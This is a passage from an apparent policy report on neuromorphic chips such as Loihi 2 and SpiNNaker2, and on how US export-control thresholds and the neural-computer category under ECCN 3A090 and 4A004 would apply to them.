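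The chip solves this problem by combining a neural network with differential equations. The conductance of phase-change cells drifts over time, which engineers normally treat as a defect, but the team found the drift predictable enough to use for part of the calculation. The Guangming Daily article *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) reports that each step takes 2.12 milliseconds and that the memory array covers 0.28 square millimetres. The chip was 50 to 478 times as fast as the GPU but only 4 to 36 times as fast as specialised accelerators, so part of its advantage over the GPU comes from how poorly this task suits a GPU.

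An array of that size is far too small to hold a large model. Continual learning would also wear out its cells. If a synapse changed with every spike, three times per second, its cell would be rewritten about 95 million times a year. Phase-change cells usually survive a million to a billion writes, so many would fail within a few years or much sooner. An algorithm that changed its weights rarely, or kept recent changes in ordinary memory, could avoid most of this wear.

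### The software gap

Intel released Lava, an open-source programming framework, alongside Loihi 2 in 2021, and said the field needed common software and benchmarks. TechInsights' *Loihi 2 Advances Spiking R&D* judged that Lava could matter as much as the chip, because no existing framework supported neuromorphic hardware adequately. Research teams are still working to connect neuromorphic systems with conventional supercomputers. *Unifying von-Neumann HPC and Neuromorphic Acceleration via the EBRAINS Research Infrastructure* (Singh, Linssen and Müller, 2026) presents a framework for workflows that use both.

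The gap has already limited the continual-learning test on Loihi 2 and the ring of neurons on SpiNNaker2. Better software can also change results greatly, as it did for the cortical model on the first SpiNNaker.

A network can also behave differently on a neuromorphic chip than in the software that trained it. Oh and Lee point out that on Loihi a spike arrives one step later than in most training software, and that the neuron resets differently after firing. For one network, using firing rates from the training software instead of rates based on the chip's own rules raised the estimated energy by up to 80%. Performance is even harder to predict. After they calibrated their simulator on one Loihi 2 network, its performance estimate for another was 11 to 22 times too low.

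The hardware itself lacks some features. Spiking transformers multiply one set of spikes by another, and a Loihi neuron core has no operation for that. Programmers can build the multiplication out of extra neurons, but those take up space and use energy.

Sparxity's chief executive says its systems are 18 times as energy-efficient as current GPUs, according to BeBeez. No single number can describe the systems' energy efficiency, because SpiNNaker2's advantage over gaming cards in the tests above ranged from about threefold to tens of thousands of times. A buyer would need measurements on the program they intend to run, and no such program exists for a brain-like general AI.

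### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, when gaming GPUs made it cheap to train large ones. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion weights. A year later, another team trained a network of that size on three machines with GPUs.

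Brain-like algorithms may have lost the same lottery. The Dragon Hatchling and SpikingBrain both reshaped their models to make them trainable on GPUs. If researchers can test a dense network in an afternoon but need a week to test a spiking one, they will learn more about dense networks, even if the spiking one would eventually have done better.

Hooker's argument shows that the success of transformers doesn't prove brain-like algorithms are inferior. But it gives little reason to expect them to be superior, since it applies equally to every idea that runs badly on GPUs, including the bad ones. Small tests can help distinguish the good ideas from the bad. In the 1990s, neural networks were already reading handwritten cheques on ordinary processors, long before anyone could train a large one. A brain-like algorithm that learned much faster from experience should likewise show some advantage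 on small problems, where even an inefficient simulation is practical. Hooker's argument would still apply if the advantage appeared only in very large networks, as many abilities of language models did.

Hardware also changes to suit successful algorithms. IBM dropped spikes when it designed NorthPole, SpiNNaker2's designers added circuits for dense multiplication, and SpiNNcloud renamed itself Sparxity as it began selling its machines for ordinary AI models. If a brain-like algorithm clearly worked, chip makers would have a strong incentive to design chips for it.

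### How quickly could AI close the gap?

In November 2026, a startup said its AI agents had designed a new CPU architecture, Frostbite, from scratch. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that executes instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 test programs that AI hadn't tuned, the figure was 3.83 times. These results came from simulations of a chip that nobody had yet manufactured, and the baseline was modest. Still, designing a new architecture is much harder than copying a known design, and a neuromorphic core is in some ways simpler than a CPU.

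Faster chip design would shorten only part of the process. The SpiNNaker2 team started work in 2013 and had working chips in 2021 and 2022, according to *Deployment of the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Supercomputer*. The team expected to finish the Dresden machine in mid-2024, but the machine began operating in April 2025. Hala Point came two and a half years after its Loihi 2 chip, and Darwin Monkey about two and a half years after its Darwin 3 chip. AI might reduce eight years of chip design to two or less, but someone would still have to manufacture the chips, test them, and assemble and debug a machine with thousands of them.

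Past growth gives a rough idea of how fast these machines would grow without AI. 汪 reports that the Zhejiang team's 2020 machine had about 100 million neurons and its 2025 machine has about 2.2 billion. If synapses grew at the same rate, a single machine would reach 10¹⁴ synapses in about 11 years. Two machines are a weak basis for a forecast. A government or large company could also reach that number sooner by buying hundreds of machines.

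Software could improve much faster. An AI agent that ports a network to a neuromorphic chip can run the same network on a GPU and compare every spike, so it can find and fix its mistakes without a human. The same method applies to much of the work that now discourages researchers, such as fitting neurons into cores and writing routines for each learning rule. That work may take months rather than years once a developer has a reason to pay for it.

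The same agents can write better sparse routines for GPUs. The measurements above show just as much room for improvement there, and hundreds of thousands of suitable GPUs already exist, so AI-written software might help GPUs first. Software also can't fit more bits into a square millimetre of SRAM, so neuromorphic machines would need a new kind of memory or external DRAM to hold 10¹⁴ weights at a reasonable cost.

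## Performance thresholds and how they would count a neuromorphic chip

Building another Hala Point would require chips from Intel, an American company, so US export controls could in principle stop the sale. Those controls have covered the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes them, identifies powerful chips mainly by a score based on peak arithmetic speed. Neuromorphic chips get much of their speed from storing weights close to the circuits that use them and skipping unnecessary calculations, so even a capable one could score very low.

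### The current thresholds

The Commerce Control List covers AI chips under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, which can be read in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Paragraphs .a and .b cover integrated circuits that have "one or more digital processing units" and meet the criteria in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | Total processing performance (TPP) | Performance density |
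|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The two measures are:

TPP = 2 × trillions of peak MACs per second × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP ÷ area in mm² of the logic dies with non-planar transistors

The factor of 2 reflects the industry's convention of counting a MAC as two operations. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. Exporters have to use the theoretical peak, which is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its literature. For chips that process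 both dense and sparse matrices, they use the dense figure. Non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface, are standard in advanced manufacturing processes.

A chip that its maker neither designed nor markets for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more, such a chip falls under 3A090.a, but the exporter may be able to use a licence exception.

The Bureau last revised its chip rules on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rules now require licences for three groups of countries, including China, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The law firm's summary lists no change to the thresholds.

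Neuromorphic chips are the kind of product the entry covers, since a note to it gives "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" as examples alongside GPUs. Whether a particular chip needs a licence depends on its score.

### Scoring an RTX 4090 and a Loihi 2

The RTX 4090 performs 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 660 × 8 = 5,280. At 4 bits, it performs twice as many operations at half the bit length, so its TPP is the same. The card is 10% over the 4,800 threshold, so it falls under 3A090.a even though NVIDIA sells it for gaming.

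The licence exception for such cards is called Notified Advanced Computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created it for chips below the top tier that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large AI systems. An exporter has to notify the Bureau before sending such a chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Whether a card counts as a data-centre product depends on how its maker designs and markets it, even if a rental firm puts thousands of the cards in racks.

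Loihi 2's TPP depends on which of Intel's figures an exporter uses. Intel's headline speed for Hala Point, which includes skipped operations, works out to about 17.4 trillion operations per second per chip, or a TPP of 139 at 8 bits. The machine's synaptic rate works out to 0.33 trillion operations per second per chip, which gives a TPP of 5.3 if each synaptic operation counts as a MAC.

| | TPP | Performance density |
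|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold in 3A090 | 1,600 | 3.2 at this TPP |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | not needed above 4,800 |
| Loihi 2, from Intel's headline speed | 139 | 4.5 |
| Loihi 2, from its synaptic operations | 5.3 | 0.17 |

The regulation's instruction to use the manufacturer's highest claim supports a score of 139, while its instruction to use dense performance supports 5.3. The sparsity rule is meant to keep skipped zeros out of the score, so 5.3 seems to fit its purpose better. The choice makes no difference for today's chip, because even 139 is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold.

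The choice of counting method would matter for a larger chip. Suppose Intel put the circuits of 26 Loihi 2 chips on one piece of silicon of about 800 mm², the size of the largest GPUs. The headline method would give it a TPP of about 3,600 and a performance density of 4.5, so 3A090.b would cover it if Intel marketed it for data centres. The synaptic method would give it a TPP of about 137, so 3A090 would not apply. If Intel sold it for robots, it would be exempt under either method.

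The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that 3A090 and its companion entry for computers, 4A090, depend on "the performance of a single chip". Hala Point therefore doesn't fall under 4A090 unless one of the chips inside it falls under 3A090. The Bureau contrasted this with ECCN 4A003, an older entry for computers that adds up performance across many chips. But 4A003's measure counts 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Loihi 2's neuron cores don't perform.

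A low score can also keep a chip made outside the US from falling under US export rules. Those rules cover a foreign-made chip only in certain cases, such as when it is the product of American technology and meets the conditions of a "foreign direct product" rule. The version for advanced computing applies to chips that reach the 3A090 thresholds. A SpiNNaker2 chip, designed in Germany and Britain, would have to perform 100 trillion 8-bit MACs per second to reach a TPP of 1,600, which is implausible for a chip that draws two watts. Other entries may still apply to neuromorphic hardware, including one for neural computers that has no TPP threshold.

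### Is adding a weight a multiply-accumulate?

The regulation defines a MAC as D = A × B + C. A synaptic operation that adds a weight w to a total V is mathematically w × 1 + V, which fits the definition if the spike is treated as a 1-bit number. The bit length would then be that of the weight, because the longer input determines it.

A manufacturer could reply that its circuit has an adder but no multiplier, so its peak rate of MACs is zero. On that reading, a chip that only added weights would have a TPP of zero however fast it was. The Bureau would have a good reason to reject this, because adding a weight gives the same result as multiplying it by one and then adding it, but the text is ambiguous.

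Intel couldn't use this argument for Loihi 2, which multiplies graded spikes by weights, and Sparxity couldn't use it for SpiNNaker2, which has MAC circuits. The dispute would arise only for a chip that had no multipliers and handled at least 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, about 300 times as many as a Loihi 2.

### Analogue arrays and planar transistors

The entry covers chips with "digital processing units", but chips like Peking University's phase-change design compute with analogue memory cells. They could still meet that condition, because nearly every analogue chip also has some digital circuits to control the array and convert its results. TPP is the combined performance of "all processing units" on the chip, which could include the analogue array.

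The Bureau would still need to decide how many bits to count for an analogue signal. Its 2022 rule set the number at 8, but the current text does not specify one. An array that performed 150 trillion MACs per second would score 2,400 at 8 bits and 1,200 at 4 bits, so this decision alone could determine whether the chip needed a licence.

The density formula also has a gap, because it divides TPP by die area but counts only area made with non-planar transistors. SpiNNaker2 is made on GlobalFoundries' 22FDX process, which uses planar transistors, so its density would be TPP divided by zero. The sensible reading is that no density threshold applies. A planar chip would then come under 3A090 only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, three times the level at which a compact non-planar chip can need a licence.

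Adding a small non-planar die to a planar product can bring it under 3A090.a, even if that die does no computing. For example, a product might have a large planar die that does all the computing, with a TPP of 1,600, and a 20 mm² non-planar die that handles communication. Only the non-planar die counts as area, so the density is 80 and the product falls under 3A090.a. Without that die, the product would not be covered at all.

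Neither gap matters much for the chips that exist now. Planar processes are older and less efficient, which makes a TPP of several thousand hard to reach. But neuromorphic designers need the newest transistors less than GPU designers do, so a rule that treats advanced transistors as a sign of a powerful chip is less reliable for neuromorphic chips.

### Similar scores, very different machines

If 3A090 did add up TPP across a whole machine, Hala Point would have a TPP of 6,080 by the synaptic method, slightly more than one RTX 4090. The two also have similar amounts of memory, but they would perform very differently on an irregular, sparse network at batch size 1.

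Hala Point can process up to 3.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses per second. By the estimates above for sparse networks, the card can process between 1.25 × 10¹¹ and 1 × 10¹² per second, depending on how neatly the active weights are arranged in memory. Hala Point would be roughly 380 to 3,000 times as fast, though the slow links between its chips could reduce that lead considerably. With large batches, the card could use its idle arithmetic units, and most of the difference would disappear.

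TPP is a good measure for the workloads that the Bureau worries about most, because training a large transformer consists mainly of dense matrix multiplication in large batches. It works poorly when most of a network's running time goes to fetching scattered weights. There, the RTX 4090's score counts arithmetic capacity that the card can't use, while Hala Point's score leaves out that system's main strength.

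Counting skipped operations wouldn't solve the problem. If one synapse in ten is active, a Loihi 2 that processes 0.33 trillion synapses per second does the work of 3.3 trillion dense MACs, and its TPP rises from 5.3 to 53. If one in a thousand is active, the TPP rises to 5,300, just above the RTX 4090's. The same chip could thus escape strict controls or fall under them, depending on the network used in the test.

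### How the measure has changed

The first version of 3A090 dealt with neuromorphic chips more explicitly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a threshold of 4,800 for bit length multiplied by trillions of operations per second, and counted almost any operation. It included a category for "primitive computational units", with examples such as artificial neurons, spiking units, analogue multipliers and memristors.

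It also had a formula for counting their work. A unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated its output from N inputs, and every adjustable weight counted as an input. A neuron with 100 synapses has 100 incoming signals and 100 weights, so N is 200 and each update counts as 399 operations. The formula counted silent synapses the same as active ones.

This would have raised Loihi 2's score a great deal. Intel says Hala Point can perform 240 trillion neuron operations per second. If each operation fully updated a neuron with about 110 synapses, the machine's average, each chip would score about 740 at 8 bits. That is 140 times its present score by the synaptic method, but still far below 4,800.

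Loihi 2 would also not have met the 2022 rule's other condition, a data rate of at least 600 GB per second to and from chips other than ordinary working memory. Hala Point's 5 terabytes per second between chips is about 4 GB per second for each chip. Loihi 2's headline speed would have qualified it only for a lower-level entry, 3A991.p, which began at 8 trillion operations per second and required a licence for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

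A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the measure to count only MACs, because companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations". One commenter had asked whether the old wording covered any kind of data processing, including by network routers, and the Bureau replied that it had never intended to cover telecommunications equipment. The new entry also dropped the data-rate condition, which had allowed a chip with slow links to escape control however fast its arithmetic was.

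The Bureau added performance density to stop buyers from getting around the rule by using more, smaller data-centre chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the strictest density limit if its area is 270 mm² or less. Three of these chips would have the same total TPP as one chip at the 4,800 threshold, and without the density limit a buyer could have imported them freely.

The rewrite took effect in November 2023, 13 months after the first rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in it the following April. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited press reports that further updates would come at least once a year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on sales to China for chips with a TPP below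 21,000 if their memory bandwidth was also below a limit.

The Bureau closed gaps in the first rule within about a year, which is fairly good evidence that it would respond if neuromorphic chips became important. But those changes were responses to chips that companies were selling. The Bureau removed the clauses on how to count spiking and analogue units when it made the formula simpler and clearer for GPUs.

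A year's delay could matter, because a new rule doesn't bring back chips that have already left the country. The Bureau imposed its 2022 controls quickly and later said that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile parts. Neuromorphic chips would be harder to stockpile than GPUs, at least at first, because nobody makes them in large numbers.

### A limit on synaptic operations

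Export controls could add a threshold for synaptic operations per second, but it is hard to decide where to set it. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion 8-bit MACs per second, about 900 times the number of synaptic operations a Loihi 2 can perform per second. A threshold at that level would not cover any current neuromorphic chip.

A threshold of 0.3 trillion synaptic operations per second would include Loihi 2, but it would also include a huge number of everyday chips if an ordinary MAC counted as a synaptic operation. Even 3A991.p, the lower-level entry, began at 8 trillion operations per second, equivalent to 4 trillion MACs per second. The Bureau would have to limit the measure to chips that process scattered, irregular spikes efficiently, and define a standard network for testing them.

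Manufacturers would then need to report measurements instead of copying a peak figure from a data sheet. Different counting methods can give very different results. Intel's headline speed for Hala Point, for example, is 26 times the speed implied by its synaptic rate. Companies found "operations" too vague in 2022, and "synaptic operations" would probably be vaguer unless the Bureau specified the weights' bit length, the share of active neurons and the number of synapses per neuron.

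Speed alone is also a poor sign of danger. A single Loihi 2 is fast, but it can hold only small networks, far smaller than even the 10 GB model that Byrnes first estimated. A low speed threshold would cover sensors, hearing devices and small robots whose chips are fast because their networks are tiny. Adding a minimum weight memory would exempt most of these products, but it would also exempt Loihi 2, which can do more only when hundreds of chips are connected.

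### Totals for whole machines

A limit on the total performance of a machine or data centre would solve that problem. The US has already used such totals for GPUs. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave countries allocations of TPP and let some companies get their own. JD Supra reports that, for certain shipments to close partners such as Japan and Germany, the Bureau had to receive a buyer's certificate in advance if the chips' combined TPP exceeded 253 million. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

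Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a total of more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing buyers from getting around the export rules by using chips remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts linked data centres together if they work as one.

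This total includes only hardware that already falls under 3A090, 4A090 or related entries. About 2,270 RTX 4090s would reach it, but a data centre full of Hala Points would count as zero. The table shows what would happen if the Bureau extended the total to neuromorphic chips, using the estimates above of how much a brain-like AI would have to store.

| Storage needed | RTX 4090s | Their total TPP | Hala Points | Their total TPP, synaptic method | Their total TPP, headline method |
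|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 1 | 5,280 | 1 | 6,080 | 160,000 |
| 100 GB | 5 | 26,400 | 6 | 36,500 | 960,000 |
| 12.5 TB | 520 | 2.7 million | 780 | 4.7 million | 125 million |
| 100 TB | 4,200 | 22 million | 5,400 | 33 million | 860 million |

If Cannell is right that the machine must store every synapse, an extended limit of 12 million would cover a neuromorphic machine with one byte per synapse. With one bit per synapse, whether the limit covered the machine would depend on the counting method. If Byrnes is right, the AI would need so little hardware that no plausible system-wide limit would stop someone from running a single copy on either kind of chip. The limit would matter only for those who wanted thousands of copies, and a better measure of neuromorphic performance wouldn't change that.

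Limits on total performance are also harder to enforce than limits on single chips. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that an operator in China could buy a computer below the limit and later upgrade it quietly with parts from other suppliers. Neuromorphic machines would be especially easy to expand because they consist of many identical boards. Exporters would have to track a customer's earlier purchases, and customers could split orders between companies.

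At present, a new rule would burden researchers most. The four largest neuromorphic machines all belong to universities or public research centres. Intel calls Hala Point a research prototype and shares its neuromorphic technology with more than 200 groups worldwide. Requiring a licence for every chip would add paperwork to experiments with hearing, touch and robot movement.

A limit on the number of chips per customer would avoid much of this. Apart from Intel's own tests of Hala Point, none of the Loihi 2 experiments described above used more than 24 chips, whereas storing 10 GB would take about 600. The Bureau could require a licence only for customers who accumulated several hundred chips, so ordinary research would not need one. It would have to lower the limit whenever a new generation of chips could each hold more weights, much as it has had to revise its thresholds for GPUs.

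## Neural computers as a listed category

The Commerce Control List already has an entry for brain-like hardware, and the entry applies regardless of speed or the number of chips. ECCN 4A004 covers three unusual kinds of computer, and its paragraph .b lists "neural computers". A single small chip or a machine the size of Hala Point can fall under this entry if it meets the definition.

### The definition

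A technical note in the eCFR defines neural computers as computational devices "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of a neuron" or a group of neurons, i.e., devices distinguished by their "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among many computational components "based on previous data".

The "i.e." makes the second half an explanation of the first, so imitating neurons isn't enough. The hardware must also be able to change its own connections in response to data it has already received, whether or not its owner uses that ability. Most of the Loihi 2 experiments described above used weights that researchers had trained on GPUs, but the chip still had learning circuits.

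This test fits brain-like learning algorithms better than TPP does, because it picks out hardware built for continual learning. It would miss a machine that ran a frozen copy of a brain-like AI.

The entry also covers components "specially designed" for a neural computer. A chip could therefore need a licence either as a neural computer or as a part of one.

Everyday names are a poor guide to these categories. 4A004.a covers "systolic array computers", but the note limits that term to computers whose users can control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates. Google's AI chips don't allow this, so they fall outside the definition even though engineers call their matrix units systolic arrays. Likewise, advertising a chip as neuromorphic doesn't make it a neural computer under 4A004.

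### Wassenaar and the European Union

The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods to control. They first drew up the lists in 1996 and normally revise them every year by consensus. The European Union has the same entry, also numbered 4A004, in Annex I to its dual-use regulation. The *Summary of amendments to Regulation EU 2021/821 for 2023* explains that the EU updates this annex to follow Wassenaar and three other international regimes.

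4A004 also lists systolic-array and optical computers. Both were popular research subjects in the 1980s and early 1990s, which suggests that governments chose the three kinds of machine together in that period. Their reason is less clear, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) revised 4A004 without giving one. Perhaps the drafters worried that floating-point speed, the usual measure for computers, would miss machines that compute in other ways.

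The 2018 revision only moved the definition from a general glossary into the entry itself. The Bureau moved 37 definitions this way because Wassenaar's drafting rules require a term used in a single entry to be defined there. In the same revision, the Bureau removed a control on robots that process three-dimensional images in real time, citing "insufficient connection to military capabilities". Governments do delete entries they consider pointless, but the survival of the neural computer entry is only weak evidence that anyone has recently thought about neuromorphic chips.

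Ordinary computers have received far more attention because their threshold keeps going out of date. It is measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, adjusted for processor type). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records a rise from 3 to 8. The threshold later rose from 16 to 29, and the *Summary of Changes* (2021) records a further rise to 70. When the Bureau adopted the 29 limit, it estimated that leaving it there would soon bring in 600 extra licence applications per year.

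The entry for neural computers has no numerical performance threshold, so it doesn't need updating as chips get faster. For the same reason, a product covered by the entry stays controlled even if it is slow or widely available.

### The empty paragraph for neural network chips

The list of general-purpose integrated circuits in 3A001.a used to include neural network integrated circuits, in paragraph a.9. That paragraph now reads only "[Reserved]" in the eCFR, so it controls nothing. Neither the Wassenaar summaries for 2013 and 2021 nor the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2018) mentions the removal, so the states must have agreed to it in another year.

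A chip therefore doesn't need a licence under 3A001.a merely because it runs neural networks. This is probably for the best, because a paragraph that controlled all such chips, with no performance threshold, would now cover the neural processors in ordinary phones.

Other paragraphs of 3A001.a could still cover some brain-like hardware for unrelated reasons:

- Paragraph a.1 covers chips hardened against radiation, which might include a neuromorphic chip for a satellite.
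- Paragraph a.2 covers several types of chip, including non-volatile memories, if they are rated to work above 125 °C or below −55 °C. Chips designed for civilian cars and trains are exempt.
- Paragraph a.7 covers FPGAs with more than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or with serial links that can send at least 500 gigabits per second in total. Some FPGA-based brain simulators may contain such parts.

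Paragraph a.14 might also cover analogue neuromorphic chips. It applies to chips that both convert signals and process the results, and analogue neuromorphic chips usually have converters that turn currents into digital numbers. At a resolution of 8 or 9 bits, the threshold is 1.3 billion samples per second. But exporters add up the rates of separate converters only if the converters are interleaved, meaning that they take turns sampling the same signal. If an array had 1,000 converters that weren't interleaved, each taking 10 million samples per second, it would make 10 billion conversions per second, but only 10 million would count towards the threshold, which is less than 1% of it.

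### Five test cases

The definition of a neural computer gives clearer answers for some devices than for others.

| Device | Designed to mimic neurons? | What changes the weights? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | yes | learning circuits on the chip | probably covered |
| SpiNNaker2 | yes | software on ARM processors | unclear |
| Inference-only spiking chip | yes | an outside computer | not covered |
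| Memristor array | depends on the design | electrical pulses | depends on what controls the pulses |
| GPU training a network | no | software | not covered |

Loihi 2 fits the category best. It imitates neurons, and its learning circuits change the weights in response to earlier signals. But it may not meet the phrase "weights and numbers", which could require the hardware to change how many connections there are as well as how strong they are. When Loihi 2 learned household objects, its programmers had laid out all the synapses in advance, and the chip only set their weights.

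A synapse with a weight of zero has no effect, however, so a chip that raises a weight from zero has in practice added a connection. This seems the better reading, because the wires on a finished chip are fixed, and the entry would cover hardly any digital chip if only physical wires counted. Intel could still argue for the narrower reading, or sell a version with the learning circuits permanently disabled, which would no longer have the capability the definition requires.

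SpiNNaker2 can change the number of connections more literally, because software can rewrite its routing tables, and it can also change the weights. But both abilities come from programs running on small general-purpose processors, and any laptop can run a program that does the same. If that counted as a "hardware capability", the phrase would not distinguish neural computers from ordinary ones.

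On the other hand, the chip's designers arranged its memory and network for spiking neurons, so a regulator could reasonably treat the machine as a whole as a neural computer. The text allows either view, so for a shipment from Germany to China, the German authorities would have to choose one under the EU's version of the entry. If they decided that software learning didn't count, other companies would have an easy way around the control. For example, a future version of Loihi 2 could update its weights using the conventional processors already on the chip, though probably more slowly.

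**An inference-only chip** runs a trained network without changing it. Its owner can load new weights, but another computer must calculate them. The chip does not meet the second half of the definition, even if it closely copies the behaviour of neurons. A large machine made of such chips could therefore run a far more capable AI than a Loihi 2 chip can hold and still fall outside the entry. If a seller packaged the machine with a computer that kept retraining it, the same question about software would arise as for SpiNNaker2.

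**A memristor array** stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, so the cell is both the connection and its weight. If circuits on the chip adjust the cells based on earlier signals, the array fits the definition well. If an outside computer calculates the new values and writes them in, the array is closer to a rewritable memory that can also multiply.

Peking University's phase-change chip uses cells of this general kind, but the drift its designers exploit comes from the passage of time, not from previous data. They also built the chip to solve equations, not to imitate neurons. It would probably fall outside the entry unless it could also learn. A self-assembled network of nanowires might satisfy even the narrowest reading if the signals passing through it made and broke contacts between the wires.

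Although a GPU changes billions of weights in response to data during training, software directs those changes, and the GPU's designers built it to multiply matrices and draw graphics. The history of US policy also supports leaving GPUs out of the neural computer category. If training a network made a GPU a neural computer, gaming cards would have needed licences for China long before October 2022, and the Bureau would have had much less reason to write 3A090.

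Exporters normally classify their own products and can ask the Bureau for an official ruling when the classification is unclear. For SpiNNaker2 and many memristor chips, a ruling would be more useful than further study of the wording.

### Licences for China and for allies

The eCFR lists 4A004 under "NS Column 2", a national-security column in the chart that shows which destinations need a licence for each reason for control. Exports to China need a licence under this column, but exports to Germany, Japan and Britain don't. If Loihi 2 is a neural computer, Intel would need a national-security licence to send a board to a laboratory in Beijing but not to one in Dresden.

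The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) revised this column based partly on the risk that buyers would divert goods to unauthorised users. It also replaced a related list of members of CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War forerunner, with a list of Wassenaar states.

Items that need a licence can still be exported if the Bureau of Industry and Security approves the application. In 2018, the Bureau approved 796 of just over 800 applications for one group of protective and detection equipment, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020). It then made some of that equipment eligible for a licence exception. This case is a poor guide to how the Bureau would treat AI hardware for China, but it shows that a control-list entry can create a lot of paperwork while blocking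 very few exports.

Few exceptions apply to a neural computer:

- An exception for low-value shipments covers orders worth up to $5,000, but only to certain countries, which don't include China. It could cover a small board for a university in Brazil.
- Group B Shipments, a broader exception for many of the same countries, isn't available, although it is for most of the chips in 3A001.a.
- Strategic Trade Authorization covers some shipments to friendly countries. The entry for neural computers doesn't rule it out, as several neighbouring entries do, but an exporter still has to meet its conditions.
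- Exceptions for replacement parts and for government use may apply to particular transactions.

Neural computers that also meet the performance thresholds in 4A090 have a separate paragraph, 4A004.z, with additional controls. The Notified Advanced Computing exception is available for these machines but not for weaker neural computers. An exporter might therefore be able to send the stronger machine to China after notifying the Bureau, yet need a full licence for the weaker one.

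### Adding a size threshold

The entry's main weakness is that it applies equally to a small learning sensor and a room full of learning chips. The Bureau could combine the definition with numerical thresholds, as it does in 4A906, a newer entry for quantum computers. That entry covers a machine with 34 to 99 working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) only if no more than one in 10,000 operations of a certain type goes wrong. The maximum error rate for coverage rises with the number of qubits, and the entry covers machines with 2,000 or more qubits regardless of their error rate.

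A similar entry for neural computers could keep the requirement for learning hardware and add a minimum amount of memory for storing weights. With a minimum of 10 GB, it would cover Hala Point but not an individual Loihi 2 chip. An RTX 4090 has enough memory, but the entry would not cover it because it has no dedicated learning circuits. The Bureau would also have to cover boards designed for large machines, much as 4A906 covers qubit circuits. Otherwise, buyers could import a Hala Point in pieces.

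Changing the Wassenaar list would be slow because Russia is a member and any member can block a proposal. The US introduced its quantum entry without waiting for every member to agree. An exception called Implemented Export Controls eases trade with countries that have adopted equivalent rules. The US could do the same for neuromorphic chips, but it would need Germany and Britain to take part because SpiNNaker2 comes from those countries.

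### Chips designed and made in China

No version of the entry would stop China from using chips that its own companies and universities design and make. Zhejiang University didn't need an American licence to build Darwin Monkey from its own Darwin 3 chips, and China isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Related entries control software and technology for developing listed computers, so an American company might need a licence to send unpublished designs for a neural computer to China. These entries don't cover published research, including many of the learning rules and chip descriptions discussed above.

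Good Chinese alternatives can also weaken the case for keeping a control. In 2015, the Bureau made certain plasma etching machines, which cut patterns into silicon wafers, eligible for an exception for civilian buyers after it found that equivalent machines were available in China. If Darwin 3 or a successor matched Loihi 2, Intel could argue that a licence requirement cost it sales without denying China anything.

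## Memory bandwidth and chip manufacture as control points

A Chinese company that designs its own AI chips may still need foreign memory or a foreign factory. US export controls cover both, and neither control depends on whether a chip counts as a neural computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the memory controls with GPUs in mind, and they don't cover chips that store their weights beside the processors. The BIS manufacturing rule comes closer to covering such chips, because on-chip memory uses many transistors.

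### Why GPUs need high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits next to the processor. The short distance allows each stack to have 1,024 data wires, compared with 32 for an ordinary graphics memory chip. One HBM3 stack supplies about 819 GB per second, and a data-centre GPU has several stacks.

Suppose a language model has 70 billion one-byte weights. At batch size 1, Blackwell Ultra's bandwidth of 8 TB per second is enough to read all the weights 114 times per second, while the RTX 4090's is enough to read them 14 times. Large batches get more use out of each weight read, but the GPU must also read separate stored data for every conversation, so it still needs fast memory.

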